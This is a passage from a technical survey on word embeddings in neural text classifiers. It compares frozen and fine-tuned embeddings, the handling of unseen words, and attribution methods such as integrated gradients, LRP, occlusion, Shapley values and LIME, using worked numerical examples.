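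With a hidden layer after the average, a word's effect can depend on the other words in the text. Take a single hidden unit that adds up the scores of "great" (2.1) and "boring" (−1.7) and applies ReLU, using a sum instead of an average to keep the example simple. Its value is 0.4 with both words, 2.1 with "great" alone, and 0 with "boring" alone. "Boring" has no effect by itself but lowers the value by 1.7 when "great" is present. One can still write 0.4 as $2.1 - 1.7$, and a network of such units allows an exact sum of this kind for any given text. But deleting "great" would lower the value by only 0.4, not by the 2.1 it contributes to the sum. With smooth functions such as tanh, even this text-specific sum is unavailable, so one has to use approximate attributions.

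Iyyer and colleagues compared their Deep Averaging Network, which has three hidden layers of ReLU units, with the same model without hidden layers, whose predictions split exactly into word contributions. Both models started from GloVe embeddings. The hidden layers raised accuracy from 83.6% to 86.3% on the two-class Stanford Sentiment Treebank. On long film reviews from IMDB, they raised it only from 89.0% to 89.4%, so giving up the exact split gained very little for long documents.

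The added layers did not solve negation in practice either. Iyyer and colleagues fed the network single words and found that it treats "not" and "n't" as strongly negative. As a result, it classifies "this movie was not good" correctly but also labels "the movie was not bad" as negative. Single-word tests help probe a deep network, but they do not decompose its prediction, because the outputs for the single words do not add up to the output for the sentence.

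### LSTMs: exact splits that disagree

In an LSTM, words influence each other by multiplication. The network updates its running state $c$ at word $t$ by

$$c_t = f_t\odot c_{t-1} + i_t\odot g_t$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The vector $g_t$ holds new content, $i_t$ sets how much of it to add, and $f_t$ sets how much of the old state to keep. All three depend on the earlier words as well as the current one, and the later values of $f$ determine how much of a word's contribution survives.

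One can still divide the result exactly among the words, and *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (Murdoch and Szlam, 2017) gives two ways to do so. The first credits each word with the change in the state when the network reads it. The second credits each word with the content it added, multiplied by all the later values of $f$. Suppose one coordinate of the state is 2 after the first word, and the second word keeps half of that and adds 0.5, giving 1.5. The words contribute 2 and −0.5 by the first method, and 1 and 0.5 by the second. Both pairs add up to 1.5, but the second word lowers the value by the first method and raises it by the second.

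Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, describe this decomposition as "exact, but not unique". Murdoch and Szlam compared the usefulness of their two methods by collecting phrases that each scored consistently high and building a classifier that only searches for those phrases. On Yelp, it reached 86.5% accuracy with the second method and 81.2% with the first, compared with 95.3% for the LSTM. The second method finds phrases that predict the label better, but this does not make its split the correct one.

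Dividing credit among single words also obscures how phrases work. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, give the example "used to be my favorite" from a negative review. Several methods that score single words rate "favorite" as neutral or negative there. Their method scores phrases instead, with "my favorite" strongly positive and "used to be" strongly negative. It has to rely on a convention to divide the effect of each non-linear function, so *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) treats the result as an approximation.

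A classifier can be sensitive to word order and still have a unique split. Foerster and colleagues built a recurrent network with no non-linear functions in its state updates. For each input symbol, the network multiplies its state by that symbol's matrix and then adds that symbol's vector. The logits are an exact sum with one term per symbol, and each term depends only on that symbol and the ones after it. Their network predicts the next character of a text. After "annual reve", the terms for "reve" alone favour an "r", as in "reverse", but adding the terms for "annual" changes the prediction to the "n" of "revenue".

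With about 1.3 million parameters, this network predicted Wikipedia text as well as an LSTM of the same size. But its input had only 27 symbols, the letters and the space, and it used a separate 216-by-216 matrix for each. A matrix of that size for each of the 400,000 words in a GloVe vocabulary would take almost 19 billion numbers.

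## Frozen and fine-tuned embeddings: what each does to transparency

An averaging classifier amounts to a list of word scores whether its vectors are frozen or fine-tuned, but the choice still affects interpretation. Fine-tuning changes the vectors of words in the labelled texts but not those of other words, so the other words' scores can become unreliable. Freezing avoids this, usually lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, and can improve it when labelled texts are scarce. But freezing also keeps the vectors for "good" and "bad" close together, however differently the classifier treats the two words.

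### Between frozen and fine-tuned

When the embeddings are frozen, training adjusts only the output weights and any layers between them and the embeddings. Fine-tuning adjusts the embeddings too, and there are compromises between the two approaches.

One is to freeze the table and train a transformation that applies to every word. Shen and colleagues passed each GloVe vector $x$ through a layer of 300 ReLU units:

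$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + c)$$

The matrix $W$ and the constants $c$ contain 90,300 numbers, compared with 120 million in an embedding table of 400,000 words. The same function applies to every word, so it also changes the vectors of words that never occur in the labelled texts. Without the ReLU, an averaging classifier could get the same result by changing its output weights $u$, because $u\cdot(Wx)$ equals $(W^{\top}u)\cdot x$. Shen and colleagues tried both this layer and ordinary fine-tuning, and used whichever did better on held-out data. Neither was best on every dataset.

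Kim gave each word two vectors, one per channel, both initialized from word2vec. Training changes one and leaves the other fixed. The convolutional network applies each filter to both and adds the results. Kim hoped the fixed copy would stop the model from drifting too far from the pretrained values, but the results were mixed. If a filter has the same weights $v$ for both channels, as Kim's description suggests, then $v\cdot x_{fixed} + v\cdot x_{tuned} = v\cdot(x_{fixed} + x_{tuned})$. The network then depends only on the sum of the two vectors, so someone interpreting it should look at the sum as well as the tuned copy.

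A penalty can also hold the vectors near their starting values. *A Comparative Study on Regularization Strategies for Embedding-based Neural Networks* (Peng, Mou and colleagues, 2015) tested a penalty of $\lambda\lVert\Phi - \Phi_0\rVert^2$, where $\Phi_0$ is the original table and $\Phi$ the current one. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary fine-tuning, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches freezing.

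### Which vectors move

The gradient shows which vectors fine-tuning can change. Let $y$ be 1 for a favourable text and 0 for an unfavourable one, and let the loss $L$ be the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If word $w$ occurs $c_w$ times in a text of $n$ words, the gradients for an averaging classifier are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e(w)} = (p - y)\,\frac{c_w}{n}\,u, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = (p - y)\,\bar{x}$$

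If a word isn't in the text, $c_w$ is zero, and so is the gradient of its vector. The gradient is also zero in convolutional networks and LSTMs, because they never look up that word's row. A word that occurs in none of the training texts therefore keeps its pretrained vector. In a convolutional network, even a word that occurs in a text gets no gradient from it if max pooling selects none of the windows containing that word.

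Fine-tuning can leave most of an embedding table unchanged. Kim's set of film-review sentences has 18,765 distinct words, so fine-tuning a 400,000-word GloVe table on it would change fewer than 5% of the rows.

Each fine-tuning step on a text moves all its word vectors in the same direction, along $u$. In the earlier example, "great boring film", $u = (2, -1)$ and the probability is 0.53. If the correct label is favourable, one step with a learning rate of 0.1 adds about $(0.031, -0.016)$ to each of the three vectors and raises each word's score by 0.078, so "boring" gains as much as "great". The two separate only over many texts, because "great" occurs mostly in favourable reviews and "boring" mostly in unfavourable ones, while the updates to "film" roughly cancel out.

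Weight decay can change the vectors of unseen words, which training otherwise leaves unchanged. It adds a penalty of $\lambda\lVert\Phi\rVert^2$ on the size of the numbers in the table. The penalty's gradient is $2\lambda e(w)$ for every word, seen or not. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of $\eta$, each step multiplies an unseen vector by $1 - 2\eta\lambda$. Peng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for one of their tasks and got the best results for this penalty alone with $\lambda = 10^{-4}$. At those values, an unseen vector would shrink to 82% of its length after 10,000 steps. Its direction would stay the same, and its contribution to the logit would shrink. This happens only if the program applies the penalty to the whole table, not just to the words in the current texts. A penalty on distance from the original table doesn't move unseen vectors, since their distance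 is zero.

### An unseen word left behind

An unseen word's score can change even if its vector does not, because training also changes $u$. Suppose fine-tuning on texts made up of "great", "boring" and "film" changes $u$ from $(2, -1)$ to $(1, -1)$ and doubles the first coordinate of all three words' vectors. The word "superb" is not in these texts.

| Word | Vector before | Score before | Vector after | Score after |
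|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | (0.9, −0.3) | 2.1 | (1.8, −0.3) | 2.1 |
| boring | (−0.6, 0.5) | −1.7 | (−1.2, 0.5) | −1.7 |
| film | (0.1, 0.2) | 0 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0 |
| superb | (0.8, −0.2) | 1.8 | (0.8, −0.2) | 1.0 |

These changes are simpler than real ones, but they isolate the problem. The three training words keep their scores, so every prediction on the training texts stays the same, and no test on those texts would detect that "superb" has lost almost half its score. An unseen word at $(0.3, 0.4)$ would change sign, from 0.2 to −0.1. The problem arises because fine-tuning stretches only some of the rows. If it had stretched the whole table, as in the argument about invertible matrices, all scores would have stayed the same.

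In *Mapping Unseen Words to Task-Trained Embedding Spaces* (2015), Madhyastha, Bansal and colleagues found signs of this in a dependency parser, a program that identifies the grammatical links between words in a sentence. They fine-tuned 100-dimensional GloVe vectors while training the parser. In a two-dimensional plot of the resulting vectors, the unseen words "horrible", "poor", "marvelous" and "magnificent" lay apart from all the seen words shown. Such plots distort distances, so the parser's accuracy is better evidence.

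To fix the mismatch, they trained a small network to predict each seen word's tuned vector from its original one, then applied it to the unseen words. In the example above, the network could learn to double the first coordinate, which would move "superb" to $(1.6, -0.2)$ and restore its score of 1.8. On web text, where 7 to 11% of the vocabulary was new to the parser, the share of words it linked correctly rose from 84.2% to 84.8% on average, and from 82.1% to 83.2% in sentences with at least one unseen word.

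The repair can go wrong for individual words. The network moved "attempted" close to "attempting" and "tried", which corrected the analysis of one sentence. But the nearest neighbours of "google" became "damned", "look" and "hash", and the parser then misparsed a sentence it had previously analysed correctly.

Madhyastha and colleagues also warn that the tuned vectors of rare words tend to overfit because they depend on few examples. For words seen fewer than three times, replacing the tuned vectors with ones predicted by a general mapping from the old vectors gave the best result on development data, 84.97%. Replacing the vectors of all words gave 84.14%, hardly better than the 84.11% with no replacement. Fine-tuning had evidently improved the vectors of frequent words in ways that the mapping could not reproduce.

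Their test on sentiment is less direct, because they repaired only the vectors of the parser that supplied sentence structures to the sentiment classifier and left the classifier itself unchanged. Film review classification improved from 48.4% to 49.5% with five grades, and from 85.7% to 86.1% with two classes.

### What fine-tuning adds to accuracy

Kim compared frozen and fine-tuned word2vec vectors in the same convolutional network on seven datasets, with the same random starting values and data splits. Zhang and Wallace (2015), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison with ten runs of tenfold cross-validation per dataset. The table shows the accuracies in per cent:

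| Task | Kim, frozen | Kim, fine-tuned | Zhang and Wallace, frozen | Zhang and Wallace, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 81.0 | 81.5 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, five grades | 45.5 | 48.0 | 46.2 | 47.1 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, two classes | 86.8 | 87.2 | 84.9 | 85.5 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 93.0 | 93.4 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| Types of question | 92.8 | 93.6 | 90.6 | 91.5 |
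| Product reviews | 84.7 | 84.3 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| Opinion phrases | 89.6 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 89.2 |

Fine-tuned embeddings give higher accuracy than frozen ones on five of Kim's datasets, but most of the gaps are small. On the question-type dataset, the 0.8-point difference amounts to four of 500 test questions. Zhang and Wallace found that average accuracy could vary by up to 1.5 points between runs that differed only in their random numbers. Their averages are therefore more reliable than Kim's results, and they show higher accuracy with fine-tuning on six of the seven datasets, by 0.3 to 0.9 points.

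Zhang and Wallace write that fine-tuned vectors did better throughout, but in their tables frozen vectors do better on opinion phrases, which average only three words. Frozen vectors also do better on six of the seven datasets when every filter covers a single word. On film reviews, for instance, they score 79.2% to fine-tuning's 77.9%, though two of the six leads are below 0.1 points. Networks with one-word filters are the closest in this comparison to classifiers that score each word separately, so the usual advantage of fine-tuning may not extend to the most transparent models.

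In *Word Embeddings and Their Use In Sentence Classification Tasks*, Mandelbaum and Shalev (2016) reimplemented Kim's network and tested it on five of the datasets Kim used. Fine-tuned vectors scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than frozen ones on four of them, but on the five-grade reviews, where Kim had found the largest gain from fine-tuning, frozen vectors scored higher, with 48.1% against 47.3%.

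All these figures are for word2vec. Zhang and Wallace also tried GloVe and report that fine-tuning helped it too, but they give accuracies only for the fine-tuned version. Fine-tuned GloVe was more accurate than fine-tuned word2vec on some datasets and less accurate on others, mostly by less than a percentage point.

Newer studies add little to this comparison. *An empirical investigation into the properties of standard word embeddings* (2026) attributes the high accuracy of its last model partly to training the embedding layer together with the other layers. But that model differs from the earlier ones in other ways, so the effect of fine-tuning is unclear. *The record is part of the task* (2026), a study of classifiers for maintenance, safety and recall reports, keeps the vectors frozen in both its LSTM and its averaging network. The only model it fine-tunes end to end is a transformer,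 so it provides no evidence about fine-tuning static vectors.

One can also fine-tune the vectors before training a classifier. *A Simple and Effective Approach for Fine Tuning Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (Al-Khatib and El-Beltagy, 2019) describes a method that continues training pretrained vectors on the labelled texts, with the class label as an extra context item for every word. Words typical of the same class then move closer together. With these vectors, an LSTM's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 49.3% on the five-grade reviews, from 86.3% to 87.7% on the two-class version and from 71.7% to 74.1% on Arabic tweets sorted by emotion. On Arabic tweets that could have several emotions, the main score fell slightly, from 50.1 to 49.8. The vectors reflect the labels but no particular classifier, so several models for the same task could use them. However, here too, words missing from the labelled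 texts can keep their old positions while other words move.

### Small training sets

Fine-tuning adds 300 adjustable numbers for each word in the training texts, which invites overfitting when there are few texts. Buechel, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Emotion from 100 Observations*, trained networks to predict numerical emotion ratings for English headlines and tweets and for short Polish and Portuguese texts. The datasets had between 192 and about 2,250 texts. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and human ratings across the four datasets, with word2vec or fastText vectors:

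| Network | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Learned from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, with hidden layers | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Convolutional | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| LSTM | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Convolutional with LSTM | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

Frozen vectors outperformed fine-tuned ones with every network. Buechel and colleagues suggest overfitting as the reason. Their set-up may have made overfitting worse for the fine-tuned versions, because every network trained for 200 passes through the data, with no held-out texts for deciding when to stop.

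The title of the work refers to a separate experiment that reduced the training set of headlines step by step. The convolutional and averaging networks on frozen vectors lost little accuracy until only about 100 headlines were left. The same was true of a linear regression on averaged frozen vectors, whose predictions can be split exactly into contributions from each word. In the main comparison, this regression reached a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.65 for the best network and 0.42 for a linear regression on counts of words and phrases. On small datasets like these, a fully transparent model therefore predicts nearly as well as the best network tested.

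The results of Peng and colleagues suggest that the advantage of freezing disappears with somewhat more data. Holding the vectors too close to their original values lowered accuracy on a dataset of about 7,000 examples of relations between marked words and on a larger sentiment dataset. Fine-tuning mostly helped a little on Kim's datasets, which have about 4,000 to 12,000 texts. Fine-tuning may start to help at a few thousand texts, but the tasks differ too much to give a precise figure.

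### Words without a pretrained vector

The simplest way to handle words missing from the pretrained table is to skip them. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026), a study of how topics are distributed through long texts, does this with GloVe and loses under 2% of the words in its four main texts, mostly names, archaic forms and dialect. For an averaging classifier, skipping a word only shortens the text, and an explanation can list the word as ignored.

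Another option is to use one vector for all unknown words. But as Madhyastha and colleagues point out, this groups many different words together. A reader therefore can't infer anything about any one of those words from a favourable score for the vector.

Kim and many others give each word that lacks a pretrained vector its own random one. If that vector stays frozen during training, the word's score $u\cdot r$ depends on the random numbers $r$ and would change with another random seed. A wider range of random numbers allows larger scores. Kim got slightly better accuracy by matching the spread of these numbers to that of the pretrained vectors, but then such a word's score can be as large as an ordinary word's. Mandelbaum and Shalev drew each coordinate from between −0.5 and 0.5, while Shen and colleagues used −0.01 to 0.01. With the same output weights, the wider range would typically make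 the random scores 50 times as large. Very small values are safer for interpretation because a word the model has learned nothing about then contributes almost nothing.

Fine-tuning lets words without pretrained vectors acquire useful ones, provided they occur in the labelled texts. The exclamation mark had no word2vec vector, so it started with a random one, whose nearest neighbours Kim lists as "2,500", "entire", "jez" and "changer". After training on film reviews, its nearest neighbours were "2,500", "lush", "beautiful" and "terrific", so the network had linked the exclamation mark with enthusiasm.

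Words without pretrained vectors can matter more than all the other differences between freezing and fine-tuning. Mandelbaum and Shalev trained classifiers to recognise which of ten people had written a tweet. About half of the 33,438 distinct words and symbols had no word2vec vector. Classifiers with frozen vectors scored 83.8%, those with fine-tuned vectors 89.2%, and those with vectors trained from a random start 89.1%. The pretrained values therefore hardly helped, and freezing random vectors for hashtags and emoticons clearly hurt performance. A linear classifier on weighted word counts, which treats every hashtag as a separate feature, did best with 92.5%.

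### Do the neighbours of a tuned vector explain the classifier?

The main argument for fine-tuning as an aid to interpretation is that it makes the table reflect the task. Kim trained the two-channel network on the two-class Stanford Sentiment Treebank and listed the nearest neighbours of several words in both channels:

| Word | Neighbours in the frozen channel | Neighbours in the fine-tuned channel |
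|---|---|---|
| bad | good, terrible, horrible, lousy | terrible, horrible, lousy, stupid |
| good | great, bad, terrific, decent | nice, decent, solid, terrific |
| n't | os, ca, ireland, wo | not, never, nothing, neither |

In the frozen channel, the closest word to "bad" is "good", because the two occur in similar sentences. Fine-tuning moves them apart. It also brings "n't" closer to other negations and away from "ca" and "wo", the fragments left when a program splits "can't" and "won't". Someone who saw only which words were close together after fine-tuning could guess that the network deals with sentiment.

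*The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025), a book-length survey, describes a similar effect in a shallow convolutional network that sorts authors into two groups. If each group has a distinctive vocabulary, the trained embedding layer can already separate the words typical of each group, before any convolution. The survey recommends inspecting the trained embedding layer to decide whether a classifier needs more layers.

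But the neighbours are only an indirect guide to what a classifier does. Kim's network with frozen vectors classifies 86.8% of the same reviews correctly, so it must also distinguish "good" from "bad". It does this with its filters and output weights, which a list of neighbours doesn't include. In an averaging classifier, only a vector's position along $u$ affects the logit, whereas distances and cosines depend on all 300 coordinates. In the "superb" example, fine-tuning changed the distances between "great", "boring" and "film" but not their scores. Word scores explain an averaging classifier better than neighbours do, with or without fine-tuning.

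Fine-tuning can also make neighbour lists misleading, because a list that covers the full vocabulary compares words that training has moved with words that it hasn't. "Superb" was 0.14 away from "great" before training and 1.0 away afterwards, although nothing in the labelled texts suggests that the two words differ.

There appears to be no controlled study of whether frozen or fine-tuned vectors give better explanations. Such a study would train the same classifier both ways and compare how faithful the explanations are, or how well people can predict the classifier's behaviour from them. Kim's neighbour lists are persuasive examples, but they don't measure either of these.

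### What a frozen table allows

A frozen embedding table can be examined once for all the classifiers that use it. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* checks its GloVe file against a checksum when loading the vectors. A checksum is a short code calculated from the whole file, which in practice changes if the file does. With frozen embeddings, the same check can establish that a classifier uses exactly the table that someone has already examined, for example for social prejudice. Error estimates such as those from GloVe-V, and attempts to trace a vector back to its corpus, are likewise valid only while the vectors stay the same. After fine-tuning, one would have to examine the changed rows again for each classifier.

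Sharing a frozen embedding table also makes classifiers easier to compare. If two averaging classifiers use the same frozen vectors, any difference between their word scores comes from their output layers. *The record is part of the task* studies how the choice of report text affects classification, and it uses a 200-dimensional GloVe table as a common control so that differences between word vectors don't affect the comparison.

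Frozen vectors are especially useful for checking words that the labelled texts lack. One can score all 400,000 words in a GloVe table and look for surprising values before anyone uses the classifier. These scores are predictions and can be wrong, but each comes from applying the same weights to an unaltered vector. Such predictions can be good, as Iyyer and colleagues found with sentiment words outside their training list. One can also score every word in a fine-tuned table, but most of the words, like "superb", would be missing from the labelled texts, so their scores would come from applying new weights to old vectors.

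Freezing the embeddings makes a linear classifier's scores for unseen words predictable, but it also forces the classifier to give similar words similar scores. Fine-tuning can adjust the embedding of each word in the training texts separately, which helps if the task depends on distinctions that GloVe blurs. For a word that occurs in a single review, however, the adjustment to its score may reflect little more than that review's label.

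Developers who fine-tune can keep some of the benefits of a frozen table by saving the original vectors $e_0(w)$. Each score then splits into two parts:

$$u\cdot e(w) = u\cdot e_0(w) + u\cdot\big(e(w) - e_0(w)\big)$$

In the worked example, the final score of "great" is 2.1, of which 1.2 comes from its pretrained vector and 0.9 from the change during fine-tuning. The score of "superb" is 1.0, all from its pretrained vector. The pretrained part also depends on the labels, because training determined $u$. But a fine-tuning part of exactly zero indicates that fine-tuning never changed the word's vector, and if a rare word has a large fine-tuning part, it is worth checking the few training texts that contain it.

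## How word attributions are computed through the embedding layer

An averaging classifier with a linear output gives every word a fixed score, but an LSTM or a classifier with a hidden layer after the average does not. People use attribution methods to explain the predictions of networks without fixed word scores. Many of these methods compute a number for every coordinate of every word vector, then reduce each word's 300 numbers to one. The averaging classifier is a good test case for both steps because we can compare the results with its exact word contributions.

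### Why the gradient stops at the word vector

The gradient of a logit lists how fast the logit would rise if each input number rose a little. This gradient can't be computed for a word directly, because the model represents the word as a row number in the embedding table, and row numbers have no values in between. If "great" is row 353, for example, there is no row 353.5. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) describes the same obstacle in networks that predict disease from genes. Each genetic variant takes the value 0, 1 or 2, and the network looks up a learned vector for that value, so there is no vector at 1.5 and therefore no gradient.

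One can differentiate the logit with respect to the word vectors, which are ordinary numbers, but not with respect to the words themselves. As Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, this gives one score per coordinate, and researchers have combined these scores in different ways. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, instead plotted each score separately in a grid with one row per word and one column for each of 60 coordinates, shaded by the absolute value of the derivative. The row for "hate" stands out, but readers can't interpret the individual cells because the coordinates don't correspond to named features.

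Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, found a way to go one step further back. The lookup multiplies the table by a list with a single 1 in the word's position. If that 1 could vary, the chain rule would give the derivative with respect to it as

$$g_i\cdot x_i = \sum_k g_{ik}\,x_{ik}$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th word and $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to that vector. Raising the 1 to 1.1 makes the word's vector 10% longer without turning it. The dot product therefore measures how fast the output changes as the word's vector grows in its own direction. Denil and colleagues applied this to the training loss and ignored the sign, but it works equally well for a logit.

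### Methods that use gradients

The simplest word score is the length of the gradient, $\lVert g_i\rVert$, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network to compute. It measures how much the logit could change if the word's vector moved a small distance in the most effective direction. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, used the squared length, which ranks the words of a text in the same order. A length has no sign, so it cannot distinguish words that support a class from words that oppose it. In one film review they analyzed, "thrilling" got a fairly high score for the class "very negative".

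Gradient times input is the dot product $g_i\cdot x_i$, at the same cost. It can be positive or negative.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients. The method starts from a reference input $x'$, for text usually a zero vector in place of every word, and moves in a straight line to the real input. It averages the gradients at $K$ points along the way:

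$$(x_i - x'_i)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_i\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{K}(x - x')\Big)$$

With enough steps, the word scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real input and the reference input, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to get within 5% of that difference, and they advise users to check the sum and add steps if it is not close enough.

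Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the logit and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the word vectors. Suppose a unit has the value $z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$ and has received the share $R_j$. Its $i$-th input then gets

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The small number $\epsilon$, for example 0.001, prevents division by zero. LRP adds up the shares each unit receives, and a word's score is the sum over its embedding coordinates. Shares pass through non-linear functions unchanged. The part of the value that comes from the constant $b_j$ is not assigned to any word. LRP takes one forward and one backward pass.

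An LSTM also multiplies values, which requires a separate LRP rule. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a content value of 2 and the product has a relevance of 1, Arras and colleagues assign all of that relevance to the content, because the gate has already determined the size of the product. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) lists alternatives. One divides the relevance in proportion to the two values, giving 0.2 to the gate and 0.8 to the content, and another gives each 0.5. Gradient times input assigns 1 to each factor, so the total is twice the product's relevance.

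### Methods that change the text

Occlusion replaces one word's vector with zeros, runs the network again and takes the difference between the two logits. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) argues for such tests on the grounds that the gradient method of Li and colleagues assumes the score is linear in the input features. Occlusion makes no such assumption, but it needs $n + 1$ forward runs for a text of $n$ words. Since an LSTM takes $n$ steps per run, the total work grows with the square of the text's length.

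Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a word's effect over different sets of other words. One starts with no words, adds them in some order and records how much the logit changes when word $i$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[z(S_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\}) - z(S_{\pi,i})\big]$$

Here $S_{\pi,i}$ is the set of words that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. A 20-word text has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so in practice one samples a few at random. Each order takes about $n$ forward passes for a text of $n$ words, so 25 orders of a 20-word text take about 500 passes.

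LIME makes many copies of the text, each with a random set of words removed, and records the classifier's output $f_s$ for each copy. Let $q_{si}$ be 1 if copy $s$ still has word $i$ and 0 otherwise. LIME then fits a linear regression,

$$\min_{a,c}\ \sum_s \pi_s\Big(f_s - c - \sum_i a_i q_{si}\Big)^2$$

and the coefficient $a_i$ is the attribution of word $i$. The weight $\pi_s$ is larger for copies that resemble the original. Its exact form is up to the user, as is the number of copies. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tried 100, 1,000 and 3,000 copies per text, each of which costs one forward run.

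### The test with a known answer

In the earlier example, the averaging classifier has the output weights $u = (2, -1)$, and "great", "boring" and "film" contribute 0.700, −0.567 and 0 to a logit of 0.133. The gradient with respect to any of the three vectors is

$$g_i = \frac{u}{n} = (0.667,\ -0.333)$$

The gradient does not depend on the word's own vector. It is the same for all three words, with a length of 0.745, so no summary of the gradient alone can distinguish them. It correctly shows that a given small shift would change the logit equally whichever word's vector is shifted, but it does not show which word produced the prediction.

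Gradient times input gives $0.667\times 0.9 + 0.333\times 0.3 = 0.700$ for "great" and recovers the contributions of the other two words exactly. Integrated gradients with a zero reference gives the same numbers, because the gradient is constant along the path. LRP with $\epsilon = 0$ gives them too. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001 in the output layer, LRP's scores shrink by 0.7%, and if the logit were only 0.001, they would shrink by half. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) instead derives the LRP scores for linear layers from gradient times input, which involves no division and so needs no $\epsilon$.

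If a removed word is replaced with a zero vector and $n$ stays at 3, occlusion and Shapley values are also exact here, as is LIME if it models the logit. Deleting the word outright gives different numbers because the remaining words then count for more. For example, deleting "film" raises the logit from 0.133 to 0.2, although "film" contributes nothing.

### Where the methods diverge

One hidden layer is enough to make the methods disagree. Suppose a network adds up the word scores $u\cdot x_i$ to a total $S$ and feeds it to two ReLU units:

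$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(S) - \mathrm{ReLU}(S - 1)$$

The logit $z$ equals $S$ as long as $S$ is between 0 and 1. Below that range it stays at 0, and above it at 1. "Great" scores 2.1, "boring" −1.7 and "superb" 1.8. The text "great boring" has a total of 0.4 and a logit of 0.4, while "great superb" has a total of 3.9 and a logit of 1. With zero vectors standing for absent words, the methods give these scores:

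| Method | "great boring": great | "great boring": boring | "great superb": great | "great superb": superb | Runs for $n$ words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0 | 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient times input | 2.1 | −1.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| LRP, $\epsilon = 0$ | 2.1 | −1.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | 2.1 | −1.7 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 20 to 300 of each |
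| Occlusion | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | $n + 1$ forward |
| Shapley values | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about $n$ forward per order |
| LIME | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 forward per copy |

For "great boring", the three methods that multiply gradients by vectors, or do the equivalent, agree. They describe how the network behaves near the actual text and on the straight line from zero to it, where the logit rises in step with $S$. Occlusion measures the effect of removing a word, and, as with the single hidden unit earlier, removing "great" lowers the logit by only 0.4.

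For "great superb", four of the seven methods give both words a score of zero. The logit is flat at $S = 3.9$, so the gradient is zero. LRP sends 2.1 to "great" through the first unit and −2.1 through the second, which cancel. Occlusion gives zero because either word alone keeps the logit at 1. These scores suggest that neither word matters, even though removing both lowers the logit to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-variable network of this kind as their main argument against plain gradients.

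Integrated gradients avoids the problem because it includes gradients from the first quarter of the path, where the logit is still rising. It needs enough steps to be accurate. The two scores should add up to the logit of 1, but they add up to only 0.78 with 10 steps and 0.975 with 20, so comparing their sum with the logit reveals the error.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values always add up to the change in the logit, apart from numerical error. The occlusion scores for "great boring" add up to −0.2, although the logit is 0.4 above its value for the empty text. Niwarthana and colleagues show that these one-at-a-time differences generally don't add up to the total change when the inputs interact. LIME's scores depend on the weights $\pi_s$. The LIME scores in the table use all four possible copies and halve a copy's weight for each missing word. Equal weights would give the Shapley values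 here, and weighting nearly complete copies more heavily would move the scores towards those of occlusion.

Even two complete methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function returning the smaller of two numbers, with the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0). On the straight path the first number is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values give each number half, since the output stays at 0 until both numbers have changed from 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other somewhat subjective.

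LRP matches gradient times input in the table because the network uses ReLU. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the two methods coincide whenever ReLU is the only non-linear function. If a single tanh unit replaces the two ReLU units, "great" in "great superb" gets 0.003 from gradient times input and 0.54 from LRP. The scores differ because the gradient is close to zero where the tanh curve is flat, while LRP uses the ratio of the unit's output to its input, which stays well above zero there.

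LRP can also depend on how a network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that have the same output for every input:

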